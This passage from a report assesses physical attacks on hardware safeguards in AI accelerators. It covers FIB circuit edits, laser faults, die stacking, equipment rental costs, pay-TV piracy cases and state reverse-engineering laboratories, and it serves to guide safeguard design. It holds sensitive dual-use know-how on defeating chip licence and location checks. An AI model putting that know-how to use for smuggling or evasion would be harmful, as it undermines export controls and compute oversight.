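None of this protects accelerators already in use. Nvidia's B200 and Rubin have FinFETs and front-side power, so infrared light still gets in through the back. TSMC planned to start volume production of A16, its back-side power process for AI chips, in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to the VLSI Symposium (2026). If the United States starts requiring stronger hardware safeguards around 2030, many of the chips covered will probably have back-side power. Safeguards for those chips need less protection from lasers and more from FIB edits.

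### Stacked dies and very large dies

A die in the middle of a stack is hard to reach by any method that needs light or direct contact. A conference panel reported in the February 2026 issue of *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* hoped that a new magnetic technique would overcome the "blindness" that complex stacks cause, but the technique existed only in theory and simulation. At the same conference, an AMD engineer described the wide, deep trenches that FIB operators have to cut in large packages. X-rays used by Oh, Wang and Von Haartman did disturb a working die through a stack, although this took longer than on an exposed die.

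Stacking protects a safeguard only if the designer puts it in a buried die. Stacking can also give attackers another target, because the connections between dies are much larger than the wires inside them. If a licence check on one die sends its result to another as a plain signal, an attacker may be able to intercept or replace that signal at the connection.

A very large die takes longer to search, but its size is a good defence only until the attacker finds the security block. An attacker who fires a laser once per second, at points one micrometre apart, would need 25 years to cover 800 mm² but only 12 days to cover a known security block of 1 mm².

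The defender can use the extra space too. Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across an accelerator. Each would check licences and stop nearby essential logic when the permission they grant runs out. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

Disabling them one by one with a FIB would be extremely hard. Even if each edit succeeded 99.9% of the time, far above the 90% guessed earlier, an attacker would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 edits without a failure, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000. The design is only a proposal. Identical blocks could also share a flaw that lets an attacker disable them all at once, so Petrie suggests using several different block designs.

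### Why safeguards may be easier to reach than the node suggests

An accelerator's node describes its densest logic, but the parts that matter to a safeguard are often larger. Programming an antifuse takes a higher voltage than ordinary logic can withstand, so the surrounding circuits need bigger transistors with thicker insulation. Input-output circuits need them too, because they handle signals from outside the chip. These circuits don't shrink as fast as the logic, so the fuse block on a 5 nm chip may resemble one on a much older chip.

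Signals that travel far across the die also tend to use the wider wires in the upper layers. If the result of a licence check has to reach the whole accelerator, an attacker might find it on one of those wires without touching the fine wiring inside the security block.

Chipmakers may themselves give attackers easier access to a chip's signals. Because back-side power makes debugging harder, Chambers asks designers to add features such as "signal risers", which bring buried signals up to where engineers can reach them. A riser near a security block would be just as useful to an attacker, so designers should avoid putting risers there, even though this makes the block harder to debug.

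The private key that signs an accelerator's reports may be stored outside the main die. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends a dedicated security module for this key. The module could be a block on the main die or a separate chip. A separate chip that stores keys in flash would almost certainly use an older process, since manufacturers rarely offer flash below 28 nm. The published attacks on 40 nm and 28 nm chips would then apply much more directly, and the attacker could practise on samples that cost a few dollars.

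A purpose-built security chip can be well protected even if it is made on an older process, because it can have shields, sensors and encrypted memory that an accelerator's designers might not want to give space to. But it has to communicate with the accelerator over wires in the package or on the circuit board. Unless the two chips authenticate every message, an attacker could forge the security chip's responses without breaking into it.

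### Manufacturing changes and attack methods

The table assumes that the attacker doesn't have the design files. "Lasers" covers both optical probing and laser faults.

| Change | Imaging the design | Reading unpowered memory | Needles and FIB edits | Lasers | Voltage and electromagnetic faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller wires | Slower, with more errors | Harder, but fuses shrink less than logic | Much harder on the finest wires | Harder to single out one signal or bit | Little effect; may help |
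| More metal layers | More layers to remove | Slightly more preparation | Harder from the front | Little effect from the back | Little effect |
| FinFET transistors | Software must learn new cells | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | Still work | Still work |
| Gate-all-around transistors | No academic papers in the 2026 survey | Makers can measure single cells | Makers' tools exist | Under study | No published test |
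| Back-side power | Wiring to remove on both sides | More preparation | May expose upper signal wires | Blocked by metal | Unclear |
| Stacked dies | Dies must be separated first | Harder for buried dies | Harder for buried dies; links between dies may be easier | Blocked for buried dies | Probably less precise |
| Very large dies | Much slower for the whole die, not for a small block | Little effect once the memory is found | Little effect on one target; room for thousands of checks | Longer search | Longer search for electromagnetic faults |

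## What hobbyists, criminals and commercial laboratories can do

People other than chipmakers can also get access to the instruments described so far. Universities rent them out by the hour, dealers sell used ones, and commercial laboratories will take a chip apart for a fee.

### What the equipment costs

A focused ion beam (FIB) costs several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year to run, according to Zonenberg and colleagues. In January 2025 they gave the University of Washington's rental rates as $200 an hour for the machine and $165 for an operator. Since November 2025 the university's Molecular Analysis Facility (2025) has charged companies $286 an hour for a FIB and $175 for staff, which raises the total by 26%, from $365 to $461.

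North Carolina State University charges companies $447 an hour for a FIB and operator (AIF, *Pricing*, 2026), while Virginia Tech charges $194 (NCFL, *Instrument Rates*, 2025). Academic users pay much less. The University of Washington, for example, charges companies $286 an hour for its FIB but its own researchers $80.

The University of Washington charges companies $99 an hour for a precision polisher that can delayer chips, according to its *MEM-C Shared Facility Rates* (2026). IOActive's team needed roughly eight hours on a polisher and four on a FIB to read a key from one RP2350. At the university's rates, including staff to run the FIB, that time would cost about $2,600, or 5% of the price of a Rubin accelerator.

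Used FIBs are sold openly. Moov, an online marketplace for chipmaking equipment, lists one that the seller describes as working and that runs on Windows NT 4.0, an operating system from 1996. A buyer who doesn't need the gas system for depositing metal can save $43,000.

| Equipment | To buy new | Second-hand or home-built | To rent, at company rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical microscope | About $8,500 for a specialised one | About €2,000 | $126 an hour |
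| Probing station | Tens of thousands of dollars | From $1,000, plus at least $200 per needle; about €420 in parts if home-built | – |
| SEM | Several hundred thousand euros for a laboratory that can read chip memory with one | – | $91–200 an hour |
| FIB | Several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year | Old models on open sale | $102–286 an hour |
| Delayering tools | €10,000–200,000 | – | $99 an hour for a polisher |
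| Operator | – | – | $92–184 an hour |

The prices come from different years, and the probing station prices are the oldest. The $8,500 microscope is from a piracy case described below and may have been second-hand.

Renting a FIB makes sense for a short job. If one costs $500,000 to buy and $50,000 a year to run, owning it for five years costs $750,000. At $286 an hour, the same money would rent one for about 2,600 hours, or ten hours a week over that period. Buying would be much cheaper for the 7,000 hours it could take to edit 1,000 accelerators.

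### Hobbyists

Hobbyists photograph dies for pleasure and share the pictures online. In 2010, volunteers on the Visual 6502 project used photographs to recover the whole circuit of the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor with about 3,500 transistors, and built a working simulation. Game enthusiasts photograph old mask ROMs to preserve the software stored in them.

Photographs of newer chips reveal less. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, compared two Huawei phone processors for the research firm SemiAnalysis. For the older one, a 7 nm-class chip, they relied on a picture by Kurnal, who publishes annotated die photographs online. It was good enough to identify and measure the processor cores and count the memory blocks. But die photographs alone couldn't show how Huawei had changed the design of the smallest cores. A similar picture of an accelerator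 would reveal very little about how its security circuit works.

Some hobbyists also probe chips at home. *Low-Cost Chip Microprobing*, a 2012 talk by Maier and Nohl, describes a basic station built for about €2,400. An old microscope cost €2,000, the arm that moves the needle cost €300, and the rest went on parts for a stage and an amplifier. The microscope's lens sits only 2 mm above the needle, which leaves little room to work; a proper probing microscope leaves 2 cm. A hard needle can scratch through the glass over a wire, but this works best on the top layer of chips that the factory didn't polish flat. Modern processors can't be probed this way.

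Maier and Nohl concluded that cheap tools are enough for simple controllers, but that smartcards require a FIB. That requirement is less of a barrier now that anyone can rent one, and TUM considers all the equipment for microprobing available to individuals second-hand. Hobbyists are limited more by their skill and by the price of accelerators ruined in the process.

A designer should assume that any attacker can open an ordinary package, photograph the die, put a needle on a wide wire near the surface of an old chip, and inject rough faults with a home-built laser, because hobbyists do all of these. A safeguard that fails against these methods will fail against almost anyone who has the chip.

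Hobbyists may also unintentionally help smugglers by publishing their methods. Maier and Nohl wanted cheaper tools because manufacturers, rather than owners, increasingly control the devices people buy. A licence lock on an accelerator gives the manufacturer this kind of control, so it could attract researchers who publish on principle.

### Pay-television piracy

Court cases over pay-television piracy give some idea of what criminals will pay for chip reverse engineering. The piracy grew out of demand that operators couldn't legally meet. *Tamper Resistance* explains that satellite operators broadcast to all of Europe but had usually bought film rights for only one or two countries, so they couldn't sell cards elsewhere. When the operator showing *Star Trek* encrypted it in 1993, German viewers had no legal way to buy it, and many students started looking for weaknesses in the cards. Ireland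 and Canada had no law against selling forged cards (Canada until 2002), so hackers there could sell them openly.

Few of the people who pirated DirecTV needed a laboratory. Hackers reverse engineered an early DirecTV card and built devices that could rewrite it, according to Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack*. A customer with one of these devices could unlock every channel on a genuine card. In 2001, DirecTV disabled an estimated 100,000 hacked cards in one evening.

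Such countermeasures forced pirates to keep paying for expertise. They paid Christopher Tarnovsky, among others, who later broke the Infineon security chip. Slashdot's *Satellite TV Hacker Tells His Story*, quoting Wired, reports that a pirate offered him $20,000 to repair disabled cards. He did the work while employed full-time as a software engineer at a semiconductor company.

A television operator can respond to a hacked card because the card is useless without the operator's broadcasts. An accelerator's issuer may not get the same chance, since an accelerator can keep computing while disconnected.

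The case of Jung Kwak includes an unusually detailed budget. Kwak's company sold satellite receivers that could show Dish Network's channels for free once the owner loaded software that imitated a Dish smartcard. Courthouse News reports that, according to prosecutors, the public had bought millions of them. In late 2007 Dish announced a new encryption system, which threatened to make the receivers unsellable.

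Kwak and two associates decided to hire hackers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2010), Kwak paid $20,000 in cash for photographs of a dissected card and offered $250,000 for the contents of its memory. He also paid for a specialised microscope, which cost $8,500 according to Softpedia's *Receiver Box Business Owner Indicted for Satellite TV Piracy Plan*. The payments and the offer total $278,500, which is about the price of five Rubin accelerators, or 28 cents per receiver if spread over a million receivers.

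It isn't clear that anyone read the memory for Kwak, or even that the photographs showed the right card. Kwak went to prison for 18 months, and a judge later ordered him to pay Dish $214.9 million, according to Satellite Today's *EchoStar, Dish Network Win Two Key Court Decisions in Ongoing Lawsuits* (2011).

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operation Decrypt Leads to Charges Against 17* (2003) describes an earlier investigation of pirates who worked together as software writers, hardware makers and distributors to produce thousands of decryption devices. DirecTV had spent more than $25 million developing its latest card. A 19-year-old admitted taking $50,000 for programs to defeat DirecTV's cards, and another defendant gave his software away online. A hardware maker admitted causing nearly $15 million in losses.

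Another thief got secret information about a DirecTV access card without attacking its chip. DirecTV had given the information to its lawyers for a lawsuit, and the lawyers hired a copying service. A worker at the service, named Serebryany, stole the information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. An accelerator's design files would be just as useful to an attacker, and many people besides the chip's designers may handle them.

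Television pirates needed attacks that cost almost nothing to repeat. Seven hours on a staffed FIB cost about $3,200 at the University of Washington's rates, which is more than any viewer would pay for pirated television but only about 6% of the price of a Rubin accelerator. So the pirates' preference for cheap copies is weak evidence that chip smugglers would avoid laboratory work on every chip. Smugglers would still prefer a shared key or a $100 modchip if they could get one.

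### Commercial laboratories and teardowns of AI chips

By the late 1990s, some pirates were hiring commercial reverse-engineering laboratories, according to *Tamper Resistance*. These laboratories got much of their business from chipmakers who suspected competitors of infringing their patents. Failure-analysis laboratories mostly help manufacturers find out why a chip doesn't work. Security-testing firms attack products for the companies that make them, or as part of certification.

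TechInsights, a Canadian firm, specialises in teardowns, which means taking products apart to learn what is in them and how the maker built them. It has examined several generations of Huawei's AI accelerators:

- **Ascend 910B.** In October 2024 Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had found a TSMC-made chip in one of these accelerators, even though Huawei was under US sanctions. TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech*.
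- **Ascend 910C.** TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses and released them to subscribers. Less than six weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that several samples contained TSMC dies and memory parts from Samsung and SK Hynix.

A detailed study of the manufacturing process takes longer. Huawei launched its Mate 80 phones in November 2025, and TechInsights published its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* in March 2026. TechInsights charges for the details, and its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* offers full density comparisons only to subscribers.

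SemiAnalysis recently built a competing laboratory in Oregon. Ahmad and Wagner write that the company did this in about a year and a half without outside investment, and that the laboratory has already earned money from teardowns of advanced data-centre chips. One job involved a stack of optical and electronic parts for a major TSMC customer. The company invites customers to commission teardowns.

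So a private company with enough money can build a laboratory for advanced chips in less than two years, but few have. SemiAnalysis claims that TechInsights had almost no credible competition for decades, and that its owners have underinvested in equipment and are now selling the company. SemiAnalysis has an obvious interest in saying this, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (2026) notes that nobody has officially confirmed the sale.

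These teardowns are only partial evidence of what the same laboratories could do to a safeguard. Ahmad and Wagner's team cut thin slices through the newer Huawei chip and measured them in a transmission electron microscope. The University of Washington rents this type of instrument to companies for $286 an hour. The finest wires repeated every 32.5 nm. The team had only a handful of slices and warned that the smallest measurements were approximate.

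The team aimed one of the slices at logic in the graphics processor but hit the memory beside it, and the strange pattern of transistors confused them until they worked out what it was by chemical analysis. The mistake did no harm in a study of manufacturing, but an attacker who made it with a focused ion beam on a working accelerator might ruin the chip.

The published results identify a chip's maker, manufacturing process and memory, but they don't include the netlist of a security block or a way to alter such a block on a working chip.

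### The same work for different customers

A picture of a circuit can help prove that a competitor copied it, help a customer make a compatible product, or help a pirate forge a card. *Tamper Resistance* describes how printer makers put security chips in cartridges to keep out rival suppliers, who pay laboratories to break the chips. Both sides are acting lawfully. Manufacturers have also given Ross Anderson's university group samples of their competitors' products to break.

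Dish Network's lawsuit against NDS, a pay-television security company in Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, concerned whether NDS had used reverse engineering for piracy. Tarnovsky, who had worked for NDS, testified that a News Corporation publisher had paid him for ten years, according to InternetNews' *Hacker Dishes on News Corp. Pirating*. Dish's lawyers claimed that his mission was to break Dish's system and flood the market with pirate cards, which they said had cost the company $900 million. NDS replied that it had only done reverse engineering, as electronics companies normally do. In 2008 the jury largely cleared NDS but found against it over a single incident, as Zetter (2008) reports in *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All*.

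In both accounts, NDS took apart a competitor's card. The accounts differ over what happened to the results, and someone watching the laboratory couldn't have told which account was true.

### What money buys and what takes practice

An attacker can buy machine time, an operator, spare chips and a teardown report, but expert judgement takes longer to acquire. *Tamper Resistance* notes that attackers can rent the equipment and buy circuit-reconstruction software, and that skilled reverse engineers are now the scarce resource.

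A rented operator only partly fills this gap. FIBs are common in physics and materials laboratories, so the operator may know the machine very well but little about security circuits, and the customer still has to work out which wire to cut. Handling the chip also takes practice. Maier and Nohl warn that beginners with a laser cutter tend to destroy chips by shorting wires, and Tarnovsky reportedly ruined about 80 chips before his first success.

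Criminals can hire an experienced reverse engineer, as the pirates did with Tarnovsky. But few such people exist, and experience with smartcards may not transfer well to an accelerator's package, cooling and much finer wires. A chipmaker's failure analysts have the most relevant experience, so a bribed or moonlighting employee could be more useful to a criminal group than a FIB.

### Who can hire a laboratory

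The public evidence shows few formal barriers. University price lists distinguish between academic and commercial customers but not between kinds of sample. But facilities have user agreements, and staff may ask what a sample is or refuse the job. An operator who sees an export-controlled accelerator might also report it.

Some uses of chip reverse engineering are punished by law after the fact. Kwak and his associates pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate a US copyright law, and pay-television operators sued Canadian laboratories at least twice. Anderson notes that some laboratories are now in China, where outsiders find the legal system harder to navigate.

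In October 2025 China put the laboratory TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List, which bars people and organisations in China from doing business with it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). They are also barred from giving it data. TechInsights still published its analysis of Huawei's new phone processor five months later, probably because anyone can resell a phone.

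Governments could require laboratories to check their customers and samples, as banks check where money comes from. This might stop a smuggler who needs to rent a FIB for a week, but it would not stop a state that owns one.

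## What is publicly known about state laboratories

Intelligence agencies rarely disclose what they can do to a chip. The public evidence comes from leaks, research programmes, purchases and the chip industry, and most of the detail concerns the United States.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked documents | Which chip a laboratory attacked, and why | More than ten years old, with no results for the best-documented attempt |
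| Published research programmes | What a state wanted to be able to do | A goal isn't a result |
| Purchases and contracts | That a named laboratory has an instrument or a task | Little about how the staff use it |
| Inference from industry | What anyone with enough money could do | No sign of whether a state has done it |

### The attempt on Apple's A4

In March 2015 The Intercept (2015) published documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. They describe a secret annual conference called the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree, which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had sponsored since 2006. Speakers presented ways to break the security of commercial electronics. Speakers from Sandia National Laboratories, a government laboratory that designs parts of nuclear weapons, discussed Apple's products.

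Two abstracts from the 2011 conference concern the A4, the processor in the iPhone 4 and the first iPad. Every A4 held the same secret key, the Group ID, which protected the start-up code. The Intercept's *Secure Key Extraction by Physical De-Processing of Apple’s A4 Processor* (2015) reproduces the abstract that explains why the intelligence agencies wanted this key. Without it, they could examine the start-up code only by first exploiting a software flaw, and Apple kept patching the flaws. The presenters wrote that the agencies were "highly dependent on a very small number of security flaws".

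With the Group ID key, analysts could decrypt the start-up code and look for new flaws that affected every A4 device. The key would not have let them sign altered code. Because all A4 chips shared the key, the laboratory could destroy as many phones as it liked while trying to extract it.

"Physical de-processing" means taking the chip apart, and the team had to do this without Apple's design files. According to published teardowns, Samsung made the A4, which contained Samsung's version of a common processor core. The team reasoned that Samsung might also have supplied the memory that stored the key, perhaps a type of electronic fuse. They planned to compare the A4 with known Samsung chips to identify the type of memory and find its location. The talk would cover their progress in locating and recovering the key.

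The other team tried to get the key without opening the chip. The Intercept's *Differential Power Analysis on the Apple A4 Processor* (2015) describes a set-up inside a working iPhone 4 for measuring the chip's emissions while it encrypted data. This abstract, too, announces only a progress report.

Neither abstract shows that the attack succeeded. Both describe the benefits that would follow "if successful", and The Intercept found nothing in the documents about how well the attacks on Apple's encryption had worked. At the 2012 conference, Sandia researchers gave a talk on the next processor, the A5. The talk had no abstract, and anyone interested had to contact a CIA official by secure phone or email. The missing abstract is very weak evidence that the work had become more sensitive because it was going well.

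The published copies of the 2011 abstracts leave out the presenters' names. The evidence for Sandia's role therefore comes from The Intercept's reporting and a catalogue entry, Snowden Archive's *Apple A4/A5 Application Processors Analysis* (2015), which lists Sandia as the subject of a related presentation.

Such a laboratory has little time before a new chip succeeds the one it is attacking. The power-analysis talk was scheduled for 15 March 2011, four days after Apple started selling the iPad 2, whose A5 processor had a new Group ID. The teams were still looking for the key of its predecessor, the A4. However, people went on using A4 devices for years.

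The documents contain one claim of success, against a different target. At the 2010 conference, researchers said they could extract the keys that Microsoft's BitLocker uses to encrypt disks. A security chip called a TPM stores those keys. The talk's title refers to power analysis, which doesn't require opening the chip's package. In February of the same year, Christopher Tarnovsky publicly described breaking a TPM with a focused ion beam (FIB) and needles. So these documents don't show a state laboratory far ahead of the best private engineer, but a few leaked conference pages probably don't include the agencies' best work.

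### The $35 million budget line

The Intercept also published three pages of the secret US intelligence budget (*Black Budget*, 2015), which cover a project called Analysis of Target Systems. According to these pages, the project spent $39.4 million in 2011, received $35.1 million in 2012 and requested $34.3 million for 2013. Its civilian staff fell from 240 to 201 over the same period.

Hardware reverse engineering and partnerships with national laboratories were only two items on the project's long list of work, which also included network protocols, passwords, encrypted internet connections and software attacks. Its budget therefore doesn't show what a chip laboratory costs. It also wasn't the budget of the CIA's conference, because the money came from the cryptologic budget, which mainly funds the NSA.

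Much of the budget for Analysis of Target Systems probably went on salaries. Another leaked budget page, NSA's *SIGINT Enabling Project* (2013), lists $17.94 million in pay and benefits for 132 positions in 2012, or about $136,000 each. At that rate, the project's 211 civilians would have cost $28.7 million, leaving about $6 million for everything else. That would buy a dozen FIBs at $500,000 each but leave nothing for the project's other work.

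The project also aimed to develop new capabilities against 50 commercial security products in 2013. Even if the whole budget had gone towards that goal, that would have been less than $700,000 per product. An agency could spend far more on one important chip, but these pages suggest that an ordinary target got a small team and a modest budget.

### US programmes for analysing chips

The budget pages leave out equipment that other agencies paid for. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran the Circuit Analysis Tools programme to develop instruments for chips at 22 nm and smaller, so that the government could keep up with the chip industry. Developers had to demonstrate a laboratory tool at 22 nm in the first phase and build an improved prototype that worked at 11 nm in the second.

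The programme had four parts: circuit edit, fault isolation, logic analysis and fast imaging. It also covered sample preparation and stacked dies. An attacker needs most of these abilities too. One of them is circuit edit, which alters a finished chip and is of little use for checking whether someone else has tampered with it.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Microelectronics & microsystems* reports that Sandia was chosen in 2015 to receive four of the tools, and that they had already led to new research on high-resolution imaging and preparing silicon samples. The accompanying photograph shows a Zeiss ORION NanoFab, which can use a helium beam.

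Sandia provides the best public evidence that a state laboratory has both the motive and the equipment to reverse engineer advanced chips. Its staff were working on Apple's processors in 2011 and 2012, and a few years later they received instruments meant for leading-edge chips. The most advanced processors on sale in 2015 were made on 14 nm processes, so a tool that met the 11 nm goal could have handled chips more advanced than any then available. But Sandia doesn't disclose which chips it examined or whether its four tools met that goal, and today's accelerators are several generations newer.

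IARPA's later programme, RAVEN, concentrated on imaging. *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts*, by Harris, Larson and colleagues at Sandia, describes RAVEN's purpose as developing microscopes that can verify chips from the supply chain. The Sandia team's job was to measure how good the recovered layouts were by comparing them with the originals.

Ordinary design software is poorly suited to counting errors in a reconstructed layout. If a speck of dirt falsely joins ten wires, the software may report one short circuit, even though the mistake affects many parts of the netlist. Sandia's method follows every wire that enters a small patch of the layout and lists where it leaves. It then does the same for the original layout and counts each missing or extra connection.

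Harris and colleagues tested this on a 22-layer patch measuring 30 by 78 micrometres, about 1/340,000 of the area of an 800 mm² die. They assumed the worst case, in which the microscope recovers the wires but none of the transistors. An examiner can still check those wires against the original, but an attacker who has only the wires can't tell what the circuit does. They were testing the scoring method, so the results don't show how quickly or accurately RAVEN's microscopes worked.

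The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had started earlier. DARPA's *TRUST* describes a programme with three one-year phases, each requiring researchers to examine more transistors in less time while catching more alterations and raising fewer false alarms. The follow-up programme, which began in 2010, was closer to the problem an attacker faces. According to DARPA's *IRIS*, it aimed to work out what a chip does without destroying the chip, using only limited information about its intended function.

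In 2011, IRIS gave a University of Southern California institute a $6.6 million contract to supply benchmark chips for the programme's tests, according to Defense Industry Daily. The programme also produced a scanning microscope that uses an infrared laser. DARPA (2014) announced that the microscope had gone to a Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana, and described the laser as probing circuits "at nanometer levels". Infrared microscopes can't separate points that close together, so the instrument probably couldn't single out a modern transistor.

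### Laboratories that check chips for tampering

The Pentagon buys only about 1% of the world's chips, according to DARPA, and can't dictate how foreign factories make them. It therefore pays laboratories to look for counterfeits and malicious changes. A federation called the Joint Federated Assurance Center coordinates this work. A U.S. Code provision of the same name gives it the task of keeping defence hardware and software free from vulnerabilities, whether accidental or deliberate.

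The NSA runs one of the federation's hardware laboratories. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists its technical reports, the latest from August 2026. The Navy laboratory at Crane managed the Pentagon's wider strategy for trusted chips from day to day, according to a 2018 Department of Defense budget document. Air Force researchers in this field work with Battelle, a private research organisation. *Applied Failure Analysis Tools and Techniques Toward Integrated Circuit Trust and Assurance* (Kimura, Waite et al., 2021) explains that people who check untrusted chips have adopted many of the tools that chipmakers use to find faults.

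Checking a chip is easier than attacking it, because an examiner doesn't have to keep the sample working and can stop after finding that the chip matches the design. So these laboratories are good evidence that a state can delayer and image advanced chips, but weaker evidence that it can alter a running one.

These laboratories also give a state trained people. Karadağ and colleagues note that hardware reverse engineering, unlike software reverse engineering, has no broad community of hobbyists and is hard to enter. Staff at a laboratory that examines chips all year get regular practice, while a criminal group would have to hire people who already have that experience. However, the same survey warns that government agencies can't independently verify their contractors' results, because the tools and data are proprietary. Some states may therefore overestimate their abilities.

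### China, Europe and other countries

In China, the clearest public evidence comes from a commercial company in Beijing, 芯愿景 (Xinyuanjing). Zhengzhou University, which is public, hired it through a public tender to prepare samples of a chip, photograph them and analyse the layout and circuit. The company's project report, *项目实施报告*, dates the work from 14 September to 20 October 2021. The university then accepted the images, the netlist and an organised version of the circuit.

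So a Chinese institution can buy circuit recovery as an ordinary service. Five weeks is fast, but it doesn't show what the company could do with an accelerator, because the time depends heavily on the chip's size and age.

Finet, a financial news site, reports that the company has analysed chips as advanced as 7 nm, and that software can do most of the work on digital chips with about a million gates. Both claims are plausible, but "analysed" could mean that the company measured the transistors and wires, as Western teardown firms do, without recovering a netlist. A whole accelerator has far more than a million gates, although a million might be enough for a security block.

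The company's report has a section on major science and technology projects it has undertaken, which suggests links with the state but doesn't show that the company works for Chinese intelligence. A Chinese agency wouldn't necessarily need the company's help, since it could also recruit failure analysts from the country's chipmakers.

The German evidence is mostly about defence. The federal government's cybersecurity research agency funded *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), which examines how to detect or prevent malicious changes to chips. It also mentions a German research programme on trustworthy electronics that ran from 2021 to 2024. Germany has public laboratories with relevant skills, such as Fraunhofer INT, which opens difficult chip packages. Switzerland's national X-ray facility holds the published resolution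 record for imaging a chip. None of this shows that either country attacks foreign chips.

The leaked documents describe British attacks on phones, but not British attempts to open chips. The Intercept reports that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, formed a joint team with the NSA in 2010 that planted malware on iPhones.

The same article quotes Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union, who thought Chinese, Russian and Israeli researchers could probably find the same flaws in Apple's products as American ones. His inference is reasonable because these countries have strong engineers and active intelligence services, but it isn't evidence of a particular laboratory, budget or successful attack in Russia or Israel.

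English-language research also gives a distorted picture of other countries. Karadağ and colleagues limited their survey to peer-reviewed papers in English and excluded technical reports. A state institute that published only in Chinese or Russian, or only in internal reports, would not appear in it.

### What a state can add to its equipment

A company can buy the same microscopes and FIBs as a state. The larger differences lie in what else a state can get.

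| Advantage | What it helps with | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Design files | Finding the security block and understanding it without imaging the chip | The state must steal them or have power over someone who holds them |
| Help from a foundry | Layouts, experienced analysts, perhaps unprogrammed chips to practise on | The foundry must be within the state's reach |
| Many samples | Learning to open and edit the chip | Little except money and supply |
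| Parallel teams | Trying several methods at once | They may all meet the same obstacle |
| Patience | Continuing after a criminal would give up | The chips lose value with age |
| Secrecy | Keeping the maker from repairing the flaw | Wide use makes discovery more likely |

Samples are the easiest of these to price. A hundred Rubin accelerators would cost about 16% of what Analysis of Target Systems received in 2012. That is a lot for one target but affordable for a state that considers the chip important.

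Parallel teams help most when their chances of failure are independent. If each of five independent teams has a 30% chance of success within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. In practice, the teams are likely to face some of the same problems. For example, if none of them knows where the key is stored, all five may spend most of the year looking for it.

A laboratory can justify spending two years on a chip if the state will use that chip for another four, but not if a better one replaces it in the meantime. The result lasts longer if the attack stays secret, because the maker of an accelerator can't correct a weakness that nobody has reported, just as Apple could patch a software flaw only once it knew about it. However, a state that shared its attack with dozens of data-centre operators would have trouble keeping it secret.

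Having the design files would probably change the outcome most. In the A4 abstracts, a well-funded laboratory was still trying to work out what kind of memory held the key and where it was. Apple and its manufacturer had that information in their design files. With those files, the attackers wouldn't have had to image the circuit or guess from Samsung's other products.

The layout saves even more time on an accelerator. If it narrowed the target from a 1 mm² security block to a square of 10 by 10 micrometres, a 12-day laser search would take less than two minutes. Getting the timing and laser settings right would take longer than that. The layout also helps an operator interpret optical signals and choose where to cut with a FIB.

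Several organisations may hold such files. In the supply chain that Sisejkovic and colleagues describe, the design's owner has readable code and a netlist. An outside design house may receive either one and turn it into a layout, which the foundry uses to manufacture the chip. The design house often adds test circuits that give access to the chip's internal state. A spy would need only one of these organisations to have poor security.

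A foundry could also alter the chip before anyone buys it. According to the study, nobody had reported a malicious circuit of this kind outside research as of 2023. The layout is more useful than such a circuit to a state that wants to defeat a safeguard on chips it already has.

A state can legally compel only the companies under its authority. The United States could order an American designer to hand over its files, but it is also the country that wants the safeguards to work. China could compel Chinese designers and foundries, which would give it experienced staff but not the layout of an American accelerator made in Taiwan. It would have to steal that layout or get it from an insider.

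Stealing keys from the company that holds them can be better still. The Intercept describes how the NSA and GCHQ broke into the computer network of Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, and took large numbers of the keys that protect mobile phone calls, without having to open any cards. If an accelerator maker kept a list of its chips' private keys, one theft could defeat the location checks on all of them without ruining any chips.

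US agencies have put substantial money into working through companies. Newspapers reported in 2013 that the SIGINT Enabling Project covertly influenced the designs of commercial products to make them easier to exploit. Its operating budget for 2012 was about $105 million, three times the budget for Analysis of Target Systems. *WikiLeaks Says CIA Targeted iPhone Supply Chain Since 2008* (Reisinger, 2017) describes another way into the iPhone that did not require breaking its processor. An agency may open a chip only when these other methods fail.

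A chip designer can limit what an attacker gains from theft. The second key in Apple's processors is different in every device, and Apple doesn't keep a copy, so a spy inside the company can't steal a list of the keys. The layout doesn't reveal them either, because all the chips share one layout. An attacker with every design file would know exactly where to look, but would still have to extract the key from each chip.

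## Scoring the difficulty of an attack

European laboratories that certify smartcards score an attack by converting the time, skill, equipment and other requirements into points and adding them up. The total is called the attack potential. The laboratories use it because they have to compare attacks consistently, even when it is hard to say which is easier, such as one that takes a month with a cheap laser and one that takes two days with a focused ion beam (FIB).

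ENISA publishes the scoring tables. They adapt the Common Criteria, an international standard for judging the security of IT products, to smartcards and similar chips. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) applies version 2 of the tables to certifications that start on or after 29 December 2025.

### How the points work

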